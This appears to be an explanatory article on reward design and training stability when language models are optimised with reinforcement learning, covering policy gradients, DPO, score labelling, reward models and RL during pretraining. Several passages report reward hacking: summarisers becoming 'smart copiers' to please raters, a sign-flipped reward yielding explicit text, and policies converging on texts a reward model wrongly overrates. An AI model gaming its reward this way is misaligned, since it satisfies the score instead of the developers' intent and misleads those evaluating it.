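# Reward design and training stability when language models are optimised on the text they generate

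## From predicting text to optimising it

Reinforcement learning on generated text trains a language model on its own output. The model writes an answer to a prompt, and a program or another model scores the answer. An optimiser then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method after pretraining, in which the model learns language by predicting text from the internet and other sources. It helped turn text predictors into chat assistants, and later produced "reasoning" models, which work through a mathematics or programming problem at length before answering.

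The score usually only approximates what the developers want, and the optimiser raises the score whether or not the text improves. The model also generates its own training data, so a bad update worsens the data for the next one, and a run can degrade quickly. Both of these recurring problems arise from the rule that converts a score into a change of weights, and that rule is short enough to derive in full.

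### Tokens, prediction and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

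Software generates text by drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the network again. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Before applying the softmax, the software divides the logits by a number called the temperature. Temperatures below 1 concentrate the draws on the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 spread them out.

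The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

over the texts $y$ in a corpus. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If a question appears there with a wrong answer four times out of five, a perfect predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8. Nothing in the loss marks that answer as worse.

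A model trained only to predict text also reproduces the clutter of the internet. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, gives the right name and then continues with stray web text about an executive order, a deadline in gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

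Another mismatch between pretraining and use is that the context in pretraining is always somebody else's text, while in use the model has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias and argued that it causes errors to accumulate. Training on text the model has generated removes the mismatch.

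### Generation as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to earn reward, and its terms apply easily to text generation. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far. Each action is the choice of one token, and its only effect is to append that token to the state. The finished text earns a reward, a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The language model is the policy, a rule that gives every possible next token a probability. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A rollout is one complete text that the policy generates for a prompt during training.

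Researchers first developed these methods for robots and game players. With language models, however, Lambert points out that the reward usually arrives once for the whole answer, and the answer does not determine the next prompt. Many implementations therefore treat the complete answer as one action, which makes the task a bandit problem, and give late tokens the same weight as early ones. They need the token-by-token view again when something happens partway through, as in a conversation with several turns.

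Training also starts from a capable model, whereas a classical system starts from random behaviour. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences, so a random policy will almost never produce a good one. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain reinforcement learning to converge in a reasonable time from a random start.

The goal is to maximise the expected reward,

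$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right],$$

where $D$ is the collection of training prompts. Frequency in a corpus plays no part in this formula. Its maximum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, however rare that answer was in human writing and whatever the reason for its high score.

A team at OpenAI demonstrated this by accident. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug reversed a second term, meant to keep the model close to ordinary language, so the output stayed fluent. The human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The staff were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished.

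### The policy gradient

Raising $J$ by gradient ascent requires its derivative with respect to the weights. The reward itself may come from a person or a test suite, and neither has a derivative. The policy gradient avoids the problem, because it needs only derivatives of the model's own probabilities. For a single prompt, the expected reward is a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

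The reward of a given text does not depend on the weights, so the gradient acts only on the probability:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and hence $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

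Sampling can estimate the gradient of the expected reward. The software generates some answers, scores them, multiplies each reward by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, and averages the results. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token in the answer receives the same weight, whether or not it contributed to the result. This estimator is the core of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992.

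In this raw form, the estimate is noisy. If all rewards are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, and better answers gain on the others only because they are pushed harder. To reduce the noise, researchers usually subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average reward for the prompt, and weight each answer by $r - b$. This difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the answer did than expected.

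The subtraction leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-gradient chapter of its Spinning Up course, gives a short proof. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The log-derivative step then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

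The argument holds for any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled answer. An average that includes the answer's own reward breaks this condition slightly. Lambert describes a variant that averages only the other answers to the same prompt, which keeps the estimate exactly unbiased.

Training code usually expresses the update as a "loss", equal to minus the average of advantage times log-probability. The name misleads people used to ordinary machine learning, where a falling loss means progress. OpenAI warns that this quantity can fall without limit on a given batch while the policy's performance collapses. The average reward on fresh rollouts is the better measure of progress.

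### An example with two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2; A earns a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. Let the two logits be the only adjustable weights. Under the softmax, the log-probability of the sampled answer rises with its own logit at a rate of 1 minus its probability, and falls with the other logit at a rate equal to the other answer's probability. Multiplying by the reward gives the push on each logit:

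| Sampled answer | Probability | Reward | Push on A's logit | Push on B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Weighted average | | | −0.16 | +0.16 |

A step of size 1 along the average lowers A's logit by 0.16 and raises B's by 0.16. B's logit started 1.386 below A's and is now 1.066 below it, which gives B a probability of $1/(1 + e^{1.066})$, or about 0.256. Repeated steps move this probability towards 1. By contrast, the gradient of the prediction loss on a corpus containing A and B in a ratio of four to one would already be zero, so B's probability would stay at 0.2.

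Subtracting a baseline of 0.2, the expected reward, gives draws of A an advantage of −0.2 and draws of B an advantage of 0.8. Each draw of A then pushes B's logit up by 0.04, and each draw of B pushes it up by 0.64. The weighted average is still 0.16, but the variance of the pushes falls from about 0.102 to 0.058.

The gradient on B's logit is B's probability times A's, so it shrinks when B is rare. At a probability of 0.001, the policy produces B about once in a thousand rollouts. If a batch contains only A, all its rewards are identical, and using the batch average as the baseline gives no update. This kind of training can therefore directly reinforce only answers that the model already gives occasionally.

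### KL divergence, entropy and the origin of the data

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over texts drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each text is under the policy than under the reference. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the two-answer example, the policy after the single step has a divergence of about 0.009 from the old policy, and a policy that always gives B has a divergence of 1.61. Swapping the two policies can change the value, and the divergence from the old policy to one that never gives A is infinite. Developers commonly compute the divergence against a reference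 model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and many subtract a multiple of it from the reward as a KL penalty.

Entropy, $H = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$, measures how varied a single policy's answers are. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. In the example, it starts at 0.50, rises to 0.69 when A and B are equally likely, and then falls towards zero as B's probability approaches 1. At zero entropy, every rollout for a prompt is the same, so there are no differences in reward to learn from.

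Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current weights, and off-policy when they come from an older version or a different model. The derivation above assumes the on-policy case, since it averages over answers from the same policy whose gradient it computes. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the batch is slightly out of date. The standard correction multiplies each term by the importance ratio. This is the text's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If a B drawn before the step in the example is reused afterwards, its ratio is 0.256/0.2, or 1.28. Ratios far from 1 can cause updates large enough to damage the policy.

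Lambert's *Definitions* notes that writers on preference tuning also call data "on-policy" when it comes from the same version of the model, such as the checkpoint where tuning began.

### From translation scores to checkable answers

In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, applied REINFORCE to small recurrent networks that summarised news, translated German and captioned images. The rewards were BLEU and ROUGE, automatic scores that count the word sequences an output shares with a human reference. They first trained each network by prediction, then switched to reinforcement for the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it to the whole sentence. The ROUGE score for summaries rose from 13.01 to 16.22, and the BLEU score for translation from 17.74 to 20.73. The gains were specific to the score used as the reward. Summaries from the network trained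 on ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the network trained on prediction alone.

Few tasks have an automatic score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the score with human judgment in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The system needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious scoring formula.

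Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. With 5,000 human comparisons they steered its prose towards positive sentiment or vivid description, and raters preferred the results to the original model's 88% and 86% of the time, respectively. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons and worked less well. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. The instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The raters even preferred these summaries to human-written ones, though the researchers disagreed.

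Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the approach to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict them. The contractors then ranked model outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to optimise the policy against it. Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the training had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

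The source of the reward changed next. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer without a model of human preferences. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used such checks to train a base model without first fine-tuning it on human demonstrations. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew longer, and the model increasingly checked and revised its own work, although the reward covered only the result and the format. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the reward did not penalise. DeepSeek-AI avoided reward models for these tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way the designers did not intend.

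Reinforcement learning still used only a small part of that model's training compute. Lambert puts it at 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining, and reports that the share has grown quickly since. By 2026 several developers, including Xiaomi and NVIDIA, were using reinforcement learning to train specialist models for different domains, then combining their skills in a single model.

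## Choosing how the reward enters training

The policy gradient is one way to turn scores into new weights. A developer can also train the model to imitate the best samples, fit it to pairs of better and worse answers, train it on text labelled with its score, or train it on text edited to raise the score. These methods need different things from the reward and fail in different ways.

A small batch shows how they treat the same data. Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, the policy gives each a probability of 0.25, and the batch contains each answer once. Four of the five routes change the weights by adding up the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, each multiplied by a number:

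| Answer | Score | Imitating the best | Policy gradient | Preference pairs | Score labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | +0.4 | +1.5β | 1, after the label "good" |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.5β | 1, after the label "good" |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5β | 1, after the label "bad" |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5β | 1, after the label "bad" |

The fifth route, editing the text, has no column because it does not start from a fixed set of answers.

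### Imitating the best samples

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, four independent draws include A 68% of the time, and the expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The weights stay the same, so every future answer costs four generations. To avoid that cost, developers fine-tune the policy on the answers they kept, using the ordinary prediction loss:

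$$L = -\sum_{y \,\in\, \text{kept}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Expert iteration repeats the cycle with the improved policy. The reward only has to rank the answers or mark some as acceptable, and the training step is as stable as any other fine-tuning. Most of the compute goes into generating text that the method then discards.

Discarding text also loses the information in its scores. A step of size 1 on the four logits raises A's probability from 0.25 to 0.475 and lowers each of the others to 0.175. B's probability falls as much as D's, even though B scored 0.6 and D scored 0.

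A model trained to imitate its own text can degenerate if nothing selects which text it imitates. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. When they trained it on its own continuations without a judge to choose among them, it learned to write meaningless but safe strings, and an evaluating model preferred its text to the original model's only 2% of the time. Adding a judge and imitating the winner raised the average on safety tests from 76.9 to 85.0 but hardly changed the quality of the text. Training on both the winner and the loser worked better. With one rollout and one rewritten text as candidates, it raised the win rate over the original model from 50% to 60% on ordinary text, and to 87% after unsafe openings.

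### Policy gradient

The policy gradient uses every answer whose score differs from the baseline. With the batch average of 0.5 as the baseline, a step of size 1 moves the probability of A to 0.355, B to 0.263, C to 0.238 and D to 0.144. C's probability falls slightly even though its multiplier is zero, because the probabilities have to sum to 1.

Any scorer will work, but the size of its scores affects the policy-gradient update. Raising A's score from 0.9 to 9 would change every number in the policy-gradient column but leave the imitation update unchanged.

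When the reward is either 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, the policy gradient is itself a form of imitation. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy succeeds on a prompt. Failures contribute nothing to the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right] = p \;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \mid r = 1 \,\right].$$

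The right-hand side is the update for imitating successful answers, multiplied by the pass rate $p$. A prompt the policy solves half the time therefore gets ten times the weight of one it solves 5% of the time. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, remove most of this imbalance by dividing each success by the measured pass rate. With $N$ samples per prompt, the weight becomes $1 - (1-p)^N$, the chance of at least one success. With 16 samples, the harder prompt has a weight of 0.56 and the easier one almost 1.

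The policy gradient needs fresh rollouts throughout training, which takes a lot of compute. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the update as simple and scalable, but notes that a single final reward leaves it unclear which tokens in a long answer caused the result.

### Preference pairs without a reward model

The method behind InstructGPT first fits a reward model to human comparisons and then optimises the policy against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to merge the two steps. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual goal of a high reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The policy that achieves this goal best has a known form:

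$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It runs over all possible texts, so nobody can compute it directly. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, assumes that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel. What remains for each answer is the scaled log-ratio $\hat r = \beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which acts as an implicit reward. Fitting the policy to the raters' choices then means minimising

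$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

averaged over the pairs. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. The weight is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves. When Rafailov's team left it out, the model could degenerate.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so each of the six pairs formed by the four answers has a weight of β/2. The narrow gap between B and C therefore counts as much as the wide one between C and D. A wins all three of its pairs, which gives it +1.5β. C wins one and loses two, so DPO pushes its probability down, whereas the policy gradient gave it a multiplier of zero.

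Pairs can still show the size of the gap between two scores if raters sometimes disagree. Under the Bradley–Terry model with these scores, raters would prefer A to B 57% of the time and A to D 71% of the time. If they always chose the same answer, no finite gap would minimise the loss, so training would keep widening the gap. Because the loss depends only on the gap, both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to texts that no rater has seen.

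DPO needs two copies of the model, one of them frozen, and no generation during training. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it controlled sentiment better than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. DPO also matched or beat PPO-based training in summarisation and dialogue. But a fixed set of pairs goes out of date as the policy changes. Online DPO, which Tan and colleagues used, avoids this by building new pairs from current rollouts, which have to be generated during training.

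### Labelling text with its score

Another option is to put the score into the text. The developer attaches a label such as "good" or "bad" to every training example and trains on all of them with the prediction loss:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \text{label}, x)$$

At generation time, the prompt includes the label for a high score. A policy that has learned the example perfectly gives A and B equal probability after the label "good", so its expected score is 0.75. With a separate label for each quarter of the scores, the policy would generate only A after the top label. The reward can be any function that sorts text into groups, and the optimiser never has to push a probability down.

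The independent writer Gwern had controlled the style of earlier poetry models by labelling each text with its author. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, however, Gwern predicts that beginning a prompt with "5 stars" would probably fail, even with many megabytes of rated text, because quality is a much subtler property than authorship.

Later results were better than this forecast, at least for properties that a program can score. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) repeatedly samples texts from the model given the label for the highest reward, sorts all the texts collected so far into five equal groups by reward, and trains the model on each group with that group's label and a KL penalty. With a toxicity classifier as the reward, the average score of the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt was 0.527 for GPT-2, 0.218 for PPO and 0.196 for Quark. Quark's text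 also stayed closer to ordinary language than PPO's. Quark needs no value network, the extra model that PPO uses to estimate expected rewards and that often doubles the number of trainable parameters. However, the toxicity scores came from the same classifier used in training, and on prompts like those in training, human raters found Quark less toxic than PPO exactly as often as the reverse.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with each sentence or line of code labelled as good or bad from the start of pretraining. The average toxicity score of the models' output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Adding the labels only in a later fine-tuning stage helped much less. Filtering out bad documents also reduced toxicity, but it deprived the model of whatever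 else those documents could teach. Labels gave the best overall trade-off between unwanted output and general ability. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) reports two exceptions: filtering led to better scores on a programming test, and a loss that directly penalises bad tokens was more robust to prompts designed to provoke toxic text.

Toxicity, leaked personal details and badly formatted Python are easier to recognise than good music, so these experiments do not resolve Gwern's doubt about quality. Later in the essay, Gwern nevertheless proposes a way to use labels, which is to list several continuations in order of human preference, train a model on the lists as plain text, and then ask it for item 1. The essay argues that this would avoid the instability of reinforcement learning, but does not settle how many ratings it would take.

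### Conditioning or optimising

A policy that maximises expected reward always gives the output with the highest expected reward, while a policy conditioned on "good" also gives other outputs that can be rated good. Conditioning should therefore preserve more variety. It also offers some protection against errors in the reward, because a developer can ask for a score that is high but still common among human texts, instead of searching for the text that the scorer most overrates.

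However, a model conditioned on scores has to learn what text looks like at every score, which is harder than producing good text, and its performance may suffer. Asking for an extreme score also brings back the scorer's errors. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning causes the loss of variety. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated samples, also gave narrow answers. A participant in the discussion *thoughts on the impact of rlhf research* saw a real but modest difference between that model and its successor, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that several passes over a model's own highly rated outputs narrow it in much the same way as a policy gradient does.

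In *Quark*, Lu and colleagues measured variety as the share of word pairs that were unique, and found 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.80 for both Quark and PPO. Quark repeatedly samples with its top label and trains on the results, so, like PPO, it gradually moves towards the maximum reward. A model that learns the labels once, from a fixed collection of human text, should keep more of that collection's variety, although the paper's experiments did not test this.

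### Editing the text through the reward model

A reward model is a neural network, so it has a derivative with respect to its input. The policy gradient makes no use of this derivative. After a music-generation run that brought no improvement, Gwern proposed dropping the policy and improving the text directly. The software would turn a text into its embeddings $e$, the vectors by which the network represents tokens, and repeatedly apply

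$$e \leftarrow e + \eta\, \nabla_e\, r_\phi(x, e)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $\eta$ the step size. Starting from answer D, each step would change the whole text at once in the direction that raises its score most steeply. A generator could then learn from the improved texts by ordinary imitation.

Gwern expected gradient ascent to use less computation than PPO and to expose the reward model's mistakes faster. A PPO run could take a day and end in a single repetitive text that the reward model wrongly scored highly. Gradient ascent from many starting points would probably find several such texts in parallel, and a person could rate them all before the next round.

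The method requires a differentiable reward, which rules out test suites and direct human scoring. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* acknowledges another serious weakness. Text consists of separate tokens, so the point in the embedding space with the highest reward may not correspond to any sensible sequence of them. Attempts to find the inputs that most strongly activate parts of other language models had already run into this problem. The essay mentions a small 2023 experiment that seemed to get round it by using an approximate gradient for the choice of token.

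PPLM, a related method from Uber, leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers each text as the model generates it. It combines gradients from GPT-2, which keep the text plausible, with gradients from a second network that detects the desired property. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, PPLM reduced the toxicity score only from 0.527 to 0.520, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 11 to 33. PPLM gave negative openings a positive continuation 9% of the time, against 47% for Quark, and its perplexity on this task reached 142. PPLM differs from Gwern's scheme in detail, but these results show how hard it is to follow such gradients without damaging the language.

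### Marking tokens instead of scoring texts

OpenAI's early work on summarisation combined a reward model with reinforcement learning. By 2020, ordinary next-token training had already produced GPT-3, and critics asked whether reinforcement learning was necessary. If a model writes "the capital of Australia is Sydney", only one word is wrong, and an annotator could mark it. Training would then raise the probability of tokens marked good and lower that of tokens marked bad. A single score for the whole text doesn't show where the error is, so the reward model and the policy have to learn what the annotator could have marked directly.

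Defenders of reinforcement learning replied that the token-level marks still need a rule to convert them into a loss. The obvious rule amounts to reinforcement learning with a horizon of one token, in which each token gets credit for its own reward but not for later ones. The proposal would therefore change where in the text rewards are given but keep the basic method. It depends on marking individual tokens, because with a horizon of one and a single reward at the end, only the last token would receive a training signal.

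The exact loss also matters. If training minimises a bad token's log-probability, $\log p$, the loss has no lower limit, so the optimiser can keep reducing $p$ long after it has become negligible. The unlikelihood loss that Korbak and colleagues tested maximises $\log(1-p)$ instead, and its effect fades as $p$ approaches zero.

Marking individual tokens works well for local errors, but a summary can omit the main point without containing a wrong token. Scores for the whole text cover such cases, and annotators can give them quickly. The dispute was also partly about why OpenAI's method had begun to work. The 2020 summarisation project used larger models and better labels than the 2019 one, and either change could have made the reward model reliable enough for reinforcement learning to succeed. Researchers have since returned to rewards for single tokens, though the methods described in *Unlocking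 Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) derive them from automatic judgments or final outcomes instead of human marks.

### Rewarding the model during pretraining

Token marking would make preference training look more like pretraining. Since 2025 several groups have tried the reverse, using ordinary text as a source of rewards. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before predicting the next token of a document. The reward was 1 if the prediction matched the document and 0 otherwise, so any text could supply problems with checkable answers.

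The experiment was far smaller than the name suggests. The team used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions and kept only tokens that were hard for a small model to predict. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On the hardest tokens, the new model's accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 20.4% for the starting model without reasoning. After further training on problems with checkable answers, the new model scored 58.3% on a reasoning test, compared with 52.7% for the starting model after the same training. The reasoning-test result is more useful, because generating a long chain of reasoning for every predicted token is impractical for most applications.

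Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, objected that starting from a trained reasoner makes it hard to tell whether the method helps a base model. Their reward also gives partial credit. It compares the probability of the true next token with and without a generated thought:

$$r = \log \frac{p_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{context and thought})}{\bar p(\text{token} \mid \text{context})}$$

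If the thought raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the thought makes the token less likely, the reward is negative. The baseline $\bar p$ is computed with a slowly updated average of the model's weights. A frozen baseline would become too easy to beat, and using the current model as the baseline would leave too little difference to reward.

RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it to only 30.9. After identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model trained with RLP scored 42.5 and the one without it 39.3, so a little over half of the original lead remained. The lead shrank more sharply for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, falling in science from 23 points to under 6 after the later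 stages. The benefit persists, but much of the early gain came from skills that standard training would have added anyway. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward to just one randomly chosen token per document, and they have yet to show how much compute it would take to cover every token.

Other projects changed what the model has to predict. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses the next sentence as the target, but the base model first needs fine-tuning so that it can follow the instruction. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) compares the network's internal representations of the generated and true continuations, so a paraphrase can also earn a reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests using the log-probability of a reference answer, given the model's reasoning, as the reward, which applies the pretraining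 criterion to fine-tuning.

All these rewards treat one existing text as the right answer, even where many continuations would be equally good. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) criticises them for this and rewards success at a task instead. Tan and colleagues split documents into 128-token pieces and replace the fixed answer with a judge, an already trained model that compares possible continuations. These can include the original text, an improved version and the policy's own rollouts. Early in training the judge mostly picks the original or improved text, but the rollouts win more often as the policy improves.

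When the goal was quality, the evaluating model preferred the new model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the same model, with the same instructions, was also the judge during training. The average on standard tests, which did not depend on that judge, rose from 47.6 to 50.8, while ordinary pretraining on the same collection of text lowered it to 46.8. The method also requires an existing stronger model and must generate and judge up to 16 rollouts for each piece of text.

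Song and colleagues go further and merge the stages into a single run. Imitating successful rollouts uses the same loss as pretraining, so they mix both kinds of data. In tests on reasoning puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model, the mixture reached higher accuracy than separate stages for the same total compute. Results at this size are weak evidence about whether the advantage would hold for a commercial model.

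### Routes in common use in 2026

Most developers still pretrain on text, then fine-tune on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this order as usual in industry. For reasoning models, the last stage generally uses a policy gradient, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the basis of these models. DPO needs less compute and remains an option where the data consist of preferences. The examples for fine-tuning are often selected samples, which the model learns to imitate. Score labels and gradient ascent on text are still used mostly in research.

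The software company JetBrains followed the standard pattern with its model Mellum 2. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers fine-tuned two versions, one for direct answers and one for longer reasoning, and trained each with a variant of GRPO. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that scores several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Every training prompt came with a programmatic check of the answer, so the developers didn't use a reward model, because they feared its noise could dominate the gradient.

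## Choosing what produces the reward

Programmatic checks like those JetBrains used cannot grade a poem or a piece of medical advice. For such tasks, the score has to come from a network trained on human judgments, a written list of criteria, or the policy itself. Each source makes different errors, and the policy learns just as readily from incorrect scores.

### Learned reward models

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a logit for every token. Its training data consist of prompts with two answers, one of which a rater preferred. The Bradley–Terry model gives each of these choices a probability of $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and the best reward model is the one that makes this product largest. Taking the logarithm turns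 the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

$$L = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Suppose a reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.7. It predicts that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(0.5), or 0.62. If the rater agrees, the loss is 0.47, and gradient descent raises the higher score and lowers the other, each at a rate of 0.38, which is 1 minus the predicted probability. If the two scores could move independently, a step of size 1 would widen the gap from 0.5 to 1.26 and raise the predicted probability to 0.78. If the rater disagrees, the loss is 0.97, and gradient descent lowers the higher score and raises the other, each at a rate of 0.62.

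Only the gap between two scores matters, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further weaknesses. The basic loss cannot represent a tie, and one number has to combine qualities that may conflict, such as helpfulness and safety. Longer answers also tend to get higher scores. The guide's remedies include a minimum gap between scores, a length penalty, and a separate output for each quality.

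Gwern raises a more basic doubt in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. Each text there appears in only one comparison, and the network might predict the result from some incidental feature of that pair without learning anything that ranks texts from different pairs. Gwern compares this to image generators that learn by trying to fool a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. When Gwern used a well-trained discriminator to rank real images, the order was strange, with outliers at both ends, which suggests that the network had memorised images. Gwern proposes collecting overlapping comparisons, calculating a Bradley–Terry score for every text by ordinary statistics, and training the network to predict those scores.

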